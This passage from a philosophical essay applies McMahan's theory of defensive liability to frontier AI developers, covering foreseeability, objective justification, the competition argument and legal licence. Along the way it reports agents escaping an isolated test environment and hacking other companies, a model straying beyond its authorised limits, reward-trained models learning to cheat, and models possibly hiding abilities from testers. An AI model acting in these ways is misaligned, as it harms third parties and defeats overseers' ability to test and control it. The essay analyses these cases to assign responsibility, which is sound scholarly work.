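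McMahan's stricter conditions for opportunistic harm have a similarly limited use. They would count against locking a company's customers out of their own files so that their complaints force the company to withdraw a model. But if an investor already owes the victims money, collecting it only enforces the debt, and the conditions don't determine whether the investor owes anything.

The thousand people at the door were protected because nobody could share the burden, so their case does not help the customers much either. If 50 million subscribers had to cover a loss of $500 million, they would pay $10 each. This might be a foolish way to compensate anyone, since collecting the money could cost more than it raised, but it is far less serious than bombing a city of taxpayers. A low threshold is therefore less alarming for payments than for killing, but it would give us no reason to charge the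 developer rather than its customers.

That reason has to come from the developer's share in producing the harm, not from fault. Lazar treats causal contribution and blame as separate dimensions of responsibility. We can therefore set the threshold for blame low enough that a careful developer can still be liable, and the threshold for contribution high enough to exempt its ordinary customers. In war, these thresholds would make many blameless soldiers liable to be killed, along with some civilians. In the AI case, the developer would be the clearest candidate for liability, and its largest backers and most specialised suppliers might be liable for smaller shares. The exact threshold for contribution would still be uncertain, but the developer would be well above it because it decided to train and release the model.

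## Whether the risk is foreseeable, and when a risk becomes a threat

On McMahan's account, a developer is liable for a disaster only if its activity carried a foreseeable risk of serious harm and the risk turned into a threat. Its decision to train and release a model may be the main cause of the disaster, but a large contribution is not enough for liability. The man whose phone sets off a bomb contributes a great deal to a death, yet he is not liable because he could not have foreseen it.

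*Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020) argues that merely choosing to use a self-driving car typically makes a person liable to some degree, so designers should, other things being equal, program the car to shift risk from bystanders to its users. This resembles McMahan's verdict on the careful driver, but it concerns the people who use a machine, not the company that makes it. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) extends the idea of reasonably foreseeable outcomes to companies whose civilian AI systems may end up in armed conflicts. It discusses what these companies ought to do, but not what they would owe if they did all of it and harm still followed.

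Published work that applies the theory of defensive liability to frontier AI developers is hard to find and may not exist. Any judgment about their liability therefore has to be extrapolated from what philosophers have said about drivers, callers and soldiers.

### What developers and researchers expect

The heads of several AI companies have described the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for governments to halt the race towards AI that far surpasses humans, collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk of xAI has said something similar. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the probability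 of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023.

These quotations are remarks rather than measurements, and people who want a halt have an obvious reason to collect alarming ones. The proposal also cites a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave less than 10%. Because the question was conditional, someone who thought such AI would never exist could still have answered 10%.

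The companies' own documents are better evidence of what they could foresee, because they deal with particular models. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes two from OpenAI. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model probably could not do so yet, but that fully characterising the risks would take further research. Later that year, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework covering four dangers:

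- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- persuasion;
- autonomous action by the model.

OpenAI would rate each model from Low to Critical on each danger, use the highest rating as the overall rating, and limit what it did with the model based on that rating. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks.

By August 2026, OpenAI also had evidence from an actual incident. Agents it was evaluating had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked other companies. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own account called the episode a "warning shot". A caller who ignores a credible warning about a bomb is no longer like McMahan's innocent caller. Similarly, a developer can be responsible in September for a danger that it could not have been expected to foresee in June.

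Some people don't take the catastrophic risks seriously. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* quotes Davi Ottenheimer, a vice president at the technology company Inrupt, who says that releasing ChatGPT while calling it dangerous looks like "little more than a cynical ploy". Other critics in the article think that talk of doom distracts companies from more likely problems such as bias and privacy breaches. Experts can also disagree widely about a single risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant wrote that one of the risks was more than 99.999% likely to be nothing.

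If Ottenheimer is right, the companies' statements are weak evidence of how large the danger is. But a man who hangs a "dangerous dog" sign on his gate just to look tough can hardly say, if the dog bites someone, that the possibility had never occurred to him. A company that has warned of catastrophe is in a similar position, though it can still offer the embarrassing defence that it had no good evidence for its warning.

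A developer might sincerely agree with the sceptics, but the harm could still be foreseeable, because McMahan's test includes what a person ought to have foreseen. It is harder to say what a company ought to foresee when experts disagree. Suppose its directors are 80% confident that there is no risk, but accept that if they are wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. They should then put the overall chance at 2%. They may reasonably believe that no catastrophe will happen, but they are not entitled to treat the risk as zero.

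The directors should give weight to people's worries only if those people have reasons that the directors could examine. If worry alone made a harm foreseeable, anyone could make a neighbour responsible for an imaginary danger by worrying about it loudly. How thoroughly the directors must investigate depends on how much harm they might do. McMahan holds that soldiers who go armed into a war zone must make "a strenuous effort" to find out whether killing would be justified, because they know they may well kill someone. He thinks civilians have a much weaker reason to investigate, since almost nothing they do affects the war. A company training one of the world's most capable models is more like the soldier, so never having tested for a danger would not excuse its failure to foresee it.

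### Foreseeing a kind of harm without its mechanism

Most people who fear a catastrophe from AI cannot describe exactly how it would happen. The careful driver could not have described her accident in advance either, since freak circumstances caused it. She is still liable, because she knew that cars sometimes hit people. A parent who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen also knows that the child may get hurt, without knowing whether the cause will be a knife, a hot pan or bleach.

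Courts apply a similar rule in negligence cases. Burri explains that they ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen "the type of hazard to the type of person" that resulted. She also reports a common complaint that foreseeability is vague enough to explain any decision a court might make. We can describe a type of hazard as broadly or as narrowly as we like. The same harm could be described as a particular sequence of commands disabling a particular hospital, which hardly anyone foresees, or as a bad effect of new technology, which everyone foresees.

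Burri's test ties responsibility to the harms that a person's precautions are meant to prevent. This suggests that a description of a risk is specific enough if a person can use it to decide what to guard against. "The agent may break into other people's computers" meets this standard because it gives a developer a reason to isolate the agent and monitor it, but "the technology may have bad effects" is too vague to guide any precautions.

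By this standard, a developer could foresee a cyberattack by its model even if the model used a technique that nobody had thought of. But if a chatbot recommends a hill walk and lightning kills the user during the walk, the developer is not responsible for the death, because none of the precautions it ought to take with a chatbot is meant to protect people from lightning.

Human extinction is a harder case. Burri says that we can learn of a danger by observing the harm or by understanding what causes it. In her example, people experiment with chemicals at home. We might notice that they often start fires in their backyards, or we might understand the reactions that cause the fires. Nobody has observed an AI system wiping out a species, so we could foresee this danger only by understanding how it might come about.

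Häggström's version of the argument starts from the claim that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. If nobody makes sure that such a machine's goals fit human values, it may develop different goals and put them before human welfare. He adds that existing systems already behave in ways that their developers have tried to eliminate. We understand this risk much less securely than chemists understand combustion, and he admits that reasonable people can disagree about when such machines will exist. But we understand it better than the undiscovered danger of bad breath in Burri's example, because we can state the reasons for the worry and run experiments that bear on it. We can also identify precautions, such as testing what a system is inclined to do and limiting what it can access.

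Häggström doubts that the tests work, because no finite number of them can cover every situation that a model will meet after release, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from its testers. On Burri's view, a dangerous activity is permissible only if people have found ways to manage its dangers. Her definition seems not to apply if no precautions would make the activity safe enough to be permissible, but a developer who argued that nobody can manage the danger would be giving up its claim that it was permitted to take the risk.

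A company might also object that this approach penalises candour, since a list of feared dangers is evidence that the company foresaw them. That would be true if only written dangers counted. On Burri's test, however, the relevant precautions are those the company ought to take, so a company does not escape responsibility by keeping no list, just as a driver who has never had her brakes checked does not escape it by having no record of a fault.

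### The numbers for a short drive

According to recent official counts, roughly 7,000 pedestrians die in traffic in the United States each year and people drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles, which is about one death for every 460 million miles. The chance that a five-mile drive to the cinema will kill a pedestrian is therefore about one in 90 million. A careful driver's chance is presumably lower, since the average includes people who are drunk or speeding. At the average rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years has a chance of about one in 900, so even a small risk becomes noticeable when a person takes it often enough.

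Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI cover the development of AI as a whole, so we have to divide them among individual releases before we can compare them with the risk of a single drive. Suppose that the world's developers will release a hundred powerful models, that each carries the same risk, and that there are no other sources of danger. These assumptions are crude, because later models may be much more dangerous than earlier ones, but they give a sense of scale.

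| Chance of catastrophe from all 100 releases | Chance per release | Compared with a five-mile drive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 450 | 200,000 times as likely |
| 10% | 1 in 950 | 95,000 times as likely |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 18,000 times as likely |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9 times as likely |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | slightly less likely |

The top row uses Bengio's figure, and the next uses the lower end of Amodei's range. The 2% is the highest chance of extinction that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept for the sake of continued AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after thirty-five of them. The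 chance of one in 100,000 corresponds to being 99.999% sure that AI will never cause a catastrophe.

McMahan counts a risk as foreseeable if people know or can see that the type of activity is dangerous, or if the agent ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk in her particular circumstances. The careful driver meets only the first condition, since a one-in-90-million risk of death is negligible.

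A frontier developer may be in the opposite position. Its type of activity has no long record of disasters, and whether that type counts as dangerous depends on how we describe it. Training a neural network to sort spam is no more dangerous than making a phone call. Training a system more capable than any before it, and then letting it operate computers, is more plausibly dangerous. But the developer has tested this particular model and has reports on what it can do. If those reports, together with the general arguments, support even a 2% chance of disaster over a hundred releases, the risk from this release is not negligible. The developer then meets McMahan's test about circumstances, and we need not settle what type of activity it is engaged in.

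The figures in the table are opinions, whereas the figure for driving is a frequency. Burri points out that a frequency depends on which cases we count as similar, and this is a much greater problem for AI than for walking a dog. If we count a new model as one more software update, then thousands of similar releases have passed without ending civilisation. If we count it as the first thing more capable than human beings, there are no earlier cases. Burri concedes that we could use a range of plausible comparisons instead of one, but this would make it even harder for people to tell whether they are above a threshold.

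We may not need a precise figure for McMahan's purposes. An estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe would have to be about 95,000 times too high for a release to be as safe as the drive. The developer's better argument is that the true risk is that low, as some sceptics believe.

Even then, the possible harm is much greater. A one-in-a-million chance matters when the harm is the destruction of a city rather than a scratch. Häggström, writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, calculates that if the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 8,000. He does not treat this as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd results. For example, crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. If we also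 count all the people who might live in the distant future, the expected number of deaths from crossing the street could be huge.

McMahan's foreseeability condition prevents the same absurd result, even though his 2011 list of factors begins with expected harm. Crossing a street is not a type of activity known to cause world wars, and a pedestrian has no special reason to expect one. Expected harm can therefore increase what someone is liable to bear once a danger is foreseeable, but a danger does not become foreseeable just because the imagined harm is large.

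### Training, release and loss of control

The driver imposes a risk on pedestrians as soon as she sets out, but she seems to threaten someone only when her car veers. If an AI developer's position is similar, it imposes risks when it trains and releases a model but poses a threat only when the system is acting beyond anyone's control and is about to harm people. On this reading of McMahan's 2005 account, nobody could hold the developer liable until very late, perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

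The case of the man with the phone suggests a different reading. McMahan says that the man already poses a threat when he has entered a number and is about to press "send". He has not yet set anything in motion, but someone will die unless something stops him. If this is what it means to pose a threat, a driver with a hidden crack in her steering may threaten a pedestrian three miles away before anything has gone wrong. A developer may likewise pose a threat the day before it releases a model, if the release will lead to disaster. If the model is harmless, the developer poses no threat at any stage.

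This second reading fits McMahan's claim that nobody is justified in driving a car that will in fact go out of control. It allows people to become liable early enough for others to intervene, but perhaps without anyone knowing that they are liable. Although a pedestrian can see a car coming towards him, the public, and perhaps even the developer, cannot see that a model still in the laboratory will cause a disaster next year. Anyone who intervenes at that point has to act on the evidence available, and may turn out to have harmed a company that was not liable.

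The three moments also do not progress steadily from safe to dangerous. A system can do damage before anyone outside the developer has used it, as the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 did while still under internal evaluation. A developer may also lose only some of its control. It may still be able to shut its system down, whereas the driver can do nothing once her car has veered. If the developer can shut the system down and does not, then unlike the driver, it is at fault for what happens next.

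McMahan's 2011 paper allows for earlier liability. It holds that armed soldiers on the unjust side of a war are liable for increasing the objective risk to innocent people, even if they never harm anyone. If the same is true of developers, they could become liable by releasing a dangerous model, or even by training one.

But those soldiers are also prepared to kill, and there is a significant chance that they will. A careful developer has no commitment to harm anyone. If the soldiers' commitment is essential to their liability, the developer is like an ordinary driver and is not liable until there is a threat. The developer could be liable much sooner if liability depends on the probability of harm instead.

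We can separate the two by imagining a farmer who has built a dam with great care. After record rainfall, there is a one-in-fifty chance that it will burst and flood a village. Draining the reservoir would remove the danger but leave him without water for his crops. The farmer has done nothing wrong and is not committed to harming anyone. Yet it seems fair that he should drain the reservoir at his own expense, since the water benefits him and the villagers never agreed to the risk. A significant probability of harm therefore seems enough to make someone liable to bear a financial loss, even if it is not enough to make them liable to be killed.

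### When the harm never comes

Suppose the rain then stops, and it becomes clear that the dam would have held. On the 2005 account, the farmer never posed a threat. The villagers acted reasonably when they made him drain the reservoir, but he was not liable to bear that loss, so they may owe him something for his crops. On the 2011 account, they owe him nothing, because he was liable for the risk itself. The 2011 answer is more plausible, since it is hard to believe that the villagers have to pay for the crops merely because the weather improved.

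A developer that had to spend money making a model safer, or forgo some income from it, has no claim to compensation if the model carried a significant risk, even if it would in fact have been harmless. The same reasoning makes an ordinary driver liable to little in advance, because her risk on any one trip is so small that hardly any burden would be proportionate to it.

The word "objective" raises a difficulty, though. Häggström describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by saying that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead in July 1945, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The physicists took a risk given what they knew, but there was no objective risk, so nobody could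 have been liable even on McMahan's 2011 account. We may still criticise the people in charge for going ahead.

The dam was different because dams like it do sometimes burst after heavy rain. If a powerful model does no harm, even over decades, we may be unable to tell whether it was like a dam that happened to hold or whether disaster was as impossible as the burning of the atmosphere. McMahan's account gives different answers in the two cases. But people have to decide in advance who should bear the costs of precautions, and they can base this decision only on the evidence they have.

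Burri counts a threat as an outcome of what a person did even if others prevent the harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the staff shut everything down for a day before any patient is harmed. The threat was real, and averting it cost the hospital money. If the danger was foreseeable and the developer's act had no objective justification, the developer is liable for that cost.

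If there was no threat and nobody incurred any costs, the developer has nothing to repair. McMahan compares liability to defence with liability in tort, the branch of law under which people pay for harm they have caused. He treats defence as "preventive justice", which distributes harm before it happens, and compensation as corrective justice, which distributes it afterwards. Once a risk has passed without incident, there is no harm for either to distribute.

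Some philosophers deny that liability requires any causal link to a threat. Lars Christie (not the Christie who wrote about the ship and the dock) offers counterexamples to the requirement in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*. Its defenders reply that people who cause no threat may still deserve harm, and that this can justify harming them in self-defence. Christie finds this reply ad hoc. McMahan also takes such cases seriously, as his example of the villain with the emptied gun shows, but he says the problem arises only when the person is culpable. If he is right, dropping the causal requirement might make a developer liable if it had recklessly released a dangerous model that by luck threatened nobody, but it would make no difference to a developer that had taken every care and whose model had also threatened nobody.

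## Whether developing frontier AI is justified, permitted or reckless

On McMahan's account, a developer whose foreseeable risk has turned into a threat can escape liability if its act was objectively justified. Developers can claim that the benefits of AI justify developing it, while some critics call developing frontier AI reckless. If either side is right, developers are not comparable to the careful driver.

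### The range the driver's case covers

Suppose a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a city's water supply. If the company ignored test results showing this risk, it was reckless and is liable under any theory that bases liability on fault. If the release was objectively justified, McMahan thinks the company is not liable. His account is distinctive only if the company acted permissibly on its evidence but the release was not objectively justified.

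| How the company acted | If liability requires culpability | On the responsibility account |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessly | Liable | Liable, and to a greater cost |
| Permissibly on the evidence, but without objective justification | Not liable | Liable, but to a smaller cost |
| With objective justification | Not liable | Not liable |

Motives complicate the table because someone can be culpable for an act that is permissible on the evidence. Bazargan imagines a dying woman and a herb that has a 50% chance of curing her and a 50% chance of killing her in agony. Giving her the herb is reasonable, but a villainous druggist who does so hoping she will die in agony is still culpable. Few AI companies are likely to want their models to hurt people, so their culpability depends mainly on whether they knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

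In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan also distinguishes justified acts from merely permissible ones. An act is permissible if it is not wrong, all things considered, but it is justified only if there is also a positive moral reason to do it. To justify releasing an AI model, a company therefore needs a positive moral reason as well as the absence of good objections.

### Good reasons for driving

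McMahan holds that if an ambulance goes out of control on its way to an accident, its driver is liable, just like a driver on an ordinary errand. He understands why we may hesitate to call her liable, since people want ambulances on the road despite the risks. But he assumes that reaching the accident would not justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. Judging the two drivers by their evidence would not distinguish them either, because the risk was so low that driving was reasonable even for an ordinary errand.

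He also doubts that we could say where an exemption for good purposes should stop. If the ambulance driver is exempt, it is unclear whether the exemption also covers someone driving a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet, or a paper on self-defence to a philosophy colloquium. Besides, a pedestrian facing a runaway car seldom knows why the driver was making the trip.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Liability comes in degrees on McMahan's own account, so a good purpose could reduce it a little for the trip to the vet and a lot for the ambulance. Also, people investigating an AI accident would have months to find out why the company released its model.

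A developer can also argue, as the ambulance driver cannot, that the good done by releasing a model may still justify the release after it has caused harm. An ambulance that crashes on its way to an accident helps nobody there, but a single release can both help millions of people and injure hundreds. In this respect, the developer is more like a bomber pilot in a just war.

### The bombers and the villagers

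In the most detailed version of the case, five airmen can save 100 civilians only by bombing a military target on a border. The debris will kill five villagers in a neutral country. McMahan supposes that everyone involved knows the facts, and he thinks that saving twenty people for each one killed is enough to justify the attack.

In 2005, McMahan thought the villagers could shoot the plane down even though the airmen were not liable. He also thought the airmen could kill the villagers first to protect themselves, and that outsiders should not intervene for either side. By 2014, he had changed his mind about the villagers, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. The villagers would be killing five people who have lost no rights, and would need a special permission to put their own lives first. He thinks such a permission would allow too much. For instance, it would let someone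 fleeing a murderer shake an innocent sightseer off a narrow public bridge to clear her escape route.

He still thinks that the villagers may jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control if this hurts none of the airmen. The 100 civilians will then die, but preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. If many more lives were at stake, even jamming the doors would be wrong. This suggests that people whom a justified AI project endangers may sometimes obstruct it peacefully, even if this leaves those it would have helped somewhat worse off.

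Uwe Steinhoff, a critic of McMahan's work on war, had argued that soldiers on the just side become liable when they endanger innocent people, and McMahan set out to answer him in *Justification and Liability in War*. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) objects that the new view takes away the villagers' right to defend themselves when they have done nothing to lose it. McMahan says that they keep their right to life, but Steinhoff sees no reason to treat the two rights differently.

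McMahan's reason might be that nobody may kill a non-liable person merely to save herself. The villagers' right to life would then not include permission to shoot the airmen. The same principle explains why he thinks you may not kill a man who is falling towards you through no fault of his own.

Steinhoff also imagines 500 neighbours who take up anti-aircraft guns to defend the five villagers. On McMahan's view, the neighbours would become liable by attacking airmen who are not liable, and the airmen could apparently kill all 500 to save 100 civilians. Steinhoff finds this unacceptable. McMahan might answer that fear for their friends largely excuses the neighbours, and that killing so many slightly responsible people would be disproportionate, as it was with the thousand attackers at the door. But he would then have to accept that the neighbours can make a justified mission unjustified by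 arming themselves.

The disagreement is partly about what liability does. McMahan argues that if the airmen were liable, even the enemy soldiers whose crimes had made the bombing necessary could be justified in killing them. Steinhoff replies that liability only removes a person's right not to be attacked. An oak tree has no right to be left standing, but that is not a reason to cut it down. On his view, the airmen are liable, but whether someone may shoot at them depends on that person's reasons.

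### Who pays for a justified harm

For a company, it matters more whether it must pay compensation for harm caused by a justified act. McMahan describes a passer-by who finds a stranger in a diabetic coma and breaks into an empty house to take some insulin. The law would make her compensate the owner. McMahan considers the view that justification exempts people only from liability to defensive harm, but he prefers the stronger view that the passer-by owes nothing. He thinks the diabetic should pay, because the diabetic received a great benefit at the owner's expense. Since the diabetic was unconscious and did nothing, this is a duty of justice rather than a liability.

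Steinhoff thinks the owner may ask the passer-by for compensation first, since she infringed his rights, and that the diabetic may then owe her something. Even if the owner had a duty to give up the insulin, he did not have to give it up for free. Similarly, a baker who has agreed to sell a cheesecake has a duty to hand it over, but the customer still has to pay.

A commercial developer may have to pay compensation whichever of these views is right. McMahan says that if the diabetic had broken in himself, he would be liable to compensate the owner, because he would have acted out of self-interest. Holding back would have been irrational but not immoral. A company that sells access to its model is also acting partly for its own benefit, whereas a charity that gave the same model to hospitals would be closer to the passer-by. And if those who benefit from a justified harm should compensate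 its victims, the company's profits are an obvious first source of compensation.

### What developers can say for themselves

The most straightforward defence of developing frontier AI is the size of the benefits. Suppose a model speeds up the search for a drug and saves 2,000 lives, but also helps someone carry out an attack that kills 100 people. The ratio is twenty to one, as it was for the bombers, but the bombers had no other way to save anyone. If two more months of testing would have prevented the attack, and 50 of the 2,000 people would have died because of the delay, then the early release saved 50 people and led to 100 deaths. Releasing the model then was not objectively justified, though the model may have been well worth building.

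This also shows that a general case for AI does little to justify a particular developer's conduct. A developer has to justify what it actually did, including its timing and safeguards, and it cannot count benefits that a safer release would have produced anyway. If the harm is human extinction, the drug cannot count in the developer's favor, because nobody would be alive to use it. The developer would have to show that refraining would have led to something equally bad.

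A developer might add that the people it endangers also stand to gain. Bazargan's explanation of why the law spares careful drivers relies on a similar point, that even people who never drive benefit from a society with cars. AI might bring better medicine even to people who never use a chatbot. If the medicine improves their prospects by more than the risk worsens them, they have some reason to accept the risk.

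Such people have less reason to complain about the risk, but someone the model later cripples has lost more than she gained. McMahan observes that a burden is partly compensated for when the person who bears it benefits on balance, but she does not benefit on balance. Because everyone else is better off, they have a reason to share her losses rather than leave her to bear them all. The company could spread those losses by compensating her and raising its prices slightly.

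The argument from competition is that if a careful company does not build a dangerous system, a less careful one will. Suppose a quarry needs a lorryload of explosives driven through a town. A careful haulier takes the job because a careless one would otherwise do it, and her lorry blows up despite her precautions. If his lorry would have destroyed twice as many houses, she may have an objective justification. But if he finds another load and drives it through the town that afternoon, she has only added a second dangerous lorry. When an AI company enters the field, its rivals usually stay in business, and its progress may encourage them to hurry.

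Two companies can both make this argument about each other, but at most one can be right that the other is less careful. It is also hard to establish what a rival would have done. The argument therefore better supports the claim that a company acted permissibly on its evidence than the claim that the facts justified its actions. It also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, so every precaution it drops to keep up with them weakens its defence.

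McMahan allows that a justified act may still make someone liable if his own earlier wrongdoing created the need for it. A company that helped to start the AI race did not necessarily do wrong by starting it, but if it misled the public about its safety work to attract investors, it could hardly cite the resulting competition as a complete defence.

### Pauses, withheld releases and a withdrawn pledge

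Whether a company is reckless depends largely on what it does when it learns of a danger. After its agents hacked other companies in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

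The shelved release is the best evidence of care. OpenAI looked for problems, found one and delayed the product before the public could be harmed. A pause after an accident is weaker evidence, in the same way that stopping after hitting a cyclist does not show that a driver was driving well. The second pause could mean that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, or that its earlier changes had not been enough. Withholding a model from the public also does not reduce the danger inside the company, where the July attack began. If OpenAI resumed training without fixing the weaknesses that had led to a pause, it would be much closer to recklessness.

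In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Withdrawing a promise is not in itself careless, just as a driver is not careless merely for taking back a promise never to drive in fog. But if Anthropic went ahead with safeguards it considered inadequate, it would knowingly take the risk, and its defence would depend heavily on the argument from competition.

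Anthropic has still paused some work since the pledge ended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments. But without the pledge, outsiders have less reason to expect a pause when a competitor is close behind. To judge whether a particular release was reckless, an investigator would need to know what the company's tests had found, what else it could have done and what the downsides of a delay would have been.

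### What a legal licence changes

A company may have broken no law, and some philosophers think that legal permission can change a person's moral position. In *Licensed to Kill*, Otsuka (2011) considers the laws of war, which allow soldiers on both sides to kill enemy soldiers. McMahan thinks it is right, for now, to have such laws, because every country claims that its war is just, and forbidding soldiers on the unjust side to fight would achieve nothing. But he thinks these soldiers still violate the rights of the people they kill.

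Otsuka asks why it would have been wrong to punish ordinary German soldiers who obeyed the laws of war in the Second World War. McMahan's reasons are mostly practical: victors might punish the wrong side, soldiers might refuse to surrender, and there would be too many people to try. Otsuka doubts that most people would think the punishment justified even if none of these problems arose. The soldiers' excuses do not fully explain this, because we punish terrorists and war criminals whose excuses are at least as good. He concludes that a morally justified legal licence gives people a moral right not to be punished for using it.

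It does not follow that the victims have lost their rights. A court may try a man fairly, find him guilty beyond reasonable doubt and imprison him for a crime he did not commit. If the state later discovers the mistake, it releases him, clears his record and sometimes compensates him. Otsuka takes the compensation as a sign that the punishment infringed the man's right, even though the state acted legitimately.

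He finds opposing evidence in how people and the law treat soldiers. People do not think a soldier is owed compensation if an enemy wounds him within the rules of war, even if his own cause was just. The laws of war also permit the deliberate killing of soldiers much more freely than any harm to civilians. This suggests that soldiers on the just side may have no right against such attacks.

McMahan answers that the law of war is meant only to limit harm, whereas morality also requires respect for rights. Otsuka suggests that McMahan could draw on G. A. Cohen's distinction between rules for regulating behaviour and basic moral principles. A rule may be the best way to cope with people's unjust beliefs and conduct, but people keep their rights however useful it is. Otsuka adds that a soldier can do wrong by using his legal right to kill. A German conscript who realised that his side's cause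 was unjust ought to have deserted, sabotaged the war effort or at least tried to do as little harm as possible.

People harmed by an AI system are more like the prisoner than the soldier, because they have not taken up arms and have no comparable permission to endanger the developer. A morally justified licence may therefore protect the developer from punishment without cancelling the victims' claim to compensation.

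Even the protection from punishment depends on why the company's conduct is lawful. If a legislature has weighed the dangers and allowed training under sensible conditions, a company that meets those conditions has something like the soldier's licence. If the legislature has never considered the question, the company is only doing what nobody has forbidden, like a farmer who sprays a new pesticide before anyone has thought to regulate it. It may be unfair to punish the farmer for breaking a rule that did not exist, but that does not justify making his neighbours bear the cost of the bees he killed.

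A government that knowingly licenses a dangerous technology for the sake of its benefits may owe compensation to the victims, along with the developer. Similarly, the state compensates an innocent prisoner because it imprisoned him.

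## When the harm comes through the AI system's own choices

An AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, can choose a plan that nobody at the company intended, whereas a car that goes out of control does not choose its direction. If harm follows, the developer may argue that the system's choice came between the company's decisions and the harm. Whether this is a good defence depends on when one party is responsible for what another does, which McMahan discusses only briefly.

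### A mother, an official and a gunsmith

Draper put the problem to McMahan. Suppose a murderer is about to kill you and you can stop him only by killing his mother. When she chose to have a child, she could have foreseen a very small chance that he would grow up to kill someone. If a small foreseeable risk makes the careful driver liable, it seems to make the mother liable too. McMahan thinks she is obviously not liable, but he finds the reason less clear.

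McMahan rejects the natural explanation, that her decision is too remote from the threat, because of another case. A government has adopted rules that wrongly permit torture, and an interrogator is about to torture an innocent woman suspected of terrorism. She cannot stop him directly, but she can somehow prevent the torture by harming an official whose specious legal arguments made the rules possible. The official is also remote from the threat, yet McMahan holds that the woman would not wrong him by harming him proportionately.

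McMahan concludes that the causal connection has to be "of the right sort" but does not try to define that sort. He says only that the official's work is part of what causes the torturer to act, whereas bringing a child into existence does not cause the child's later acts in anything like the same way.

Lazar's gunsmith supplied the weapon for her customer's attack on his former boss but had no influence on his decision to attack. Lazar reads McMahan's account as still making her minimally responsible. The boss would then be permitted to kill her if he could save himself only by using her as a shield, which Lazar finds counterintuitive. McMahan could answer that using her as a shield takes advantage of her body, and that the conditions for liability to this kind of harm are stricter. Either way, the example does not show that she owes nothing towards the boss's hospital bill.

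The best explanation of the difference between the mother and the other two is that the official and the gunsmith contributed to what somebody did, while the mother only created the person who did it. The official influenced the decision, and the gunsmith supplied the weapon. Foreseeability doesn't explain the difference, since the mother could foresee some risk, and neither does fault, since the gunsmith did nothing wrong. To test this explanation, suppose the mother had praised her son throughout his childhood whenever he hurt another child to get what he wanted. She would then seem partly responsible for how he behaves. Creating him is not enough to make her responsible for his acts, but she can still be responsible if she also shaped them.

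The line between creating a person and equipping him for a particular deed is not sharp. Lazar's list of the ways civilians contribute to a war includes a mother who brings up a strong, lethal son. Most upbringing falls somewhere between the two, and a son also has teachers, friends and years in which to make up his own mind.

### What a developer contributes besides the model

A developer creates its model, but it differs from the mother because it sets out to produce particular dispositions, whereas parents cannot choose their child's character. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring fails to detect cheating, training can make cheating more likely, even if the developer does not want it to. Similarly, a school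 that pays its teachers according to exam results and never checks for cheating contributes to the cheating that follows, even if its rules forbid it.

This is the most important difference between the developer and the mother, because it makes the developer part of the cause of what the system does. The developer also has more influence in one respect than the official, who was advising people with characters of their own. But it has a better defence, because the official argued for torture, while developers generally try to train their models not to do harm.

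The developer may also keep control of the model, whereas the gunsmith loses control of the gun when she sells it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this control and is closer to the gunsmith, but this does not obviously reduce its responsibility, since it chose to give up control and could foresee what some people might do with the model. Unlike the mother, who has no right to control her adult son, a developer has the right to control its system, unless the system has moral claims of its own.

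A developer's ability to monitor its system and switch it off matters mainly for deciding whether the developer is at fault. A developer that monitors its system carefully and still misses the danger is not to blame, but it keeps whatever responsibility it has for training and running the system.

Profit matters least, because the gunsmith would have contributed just as much to the attack if she had given the gun away. Her profit may be a reason to ask her to pay, but it does not connect her to the attack.

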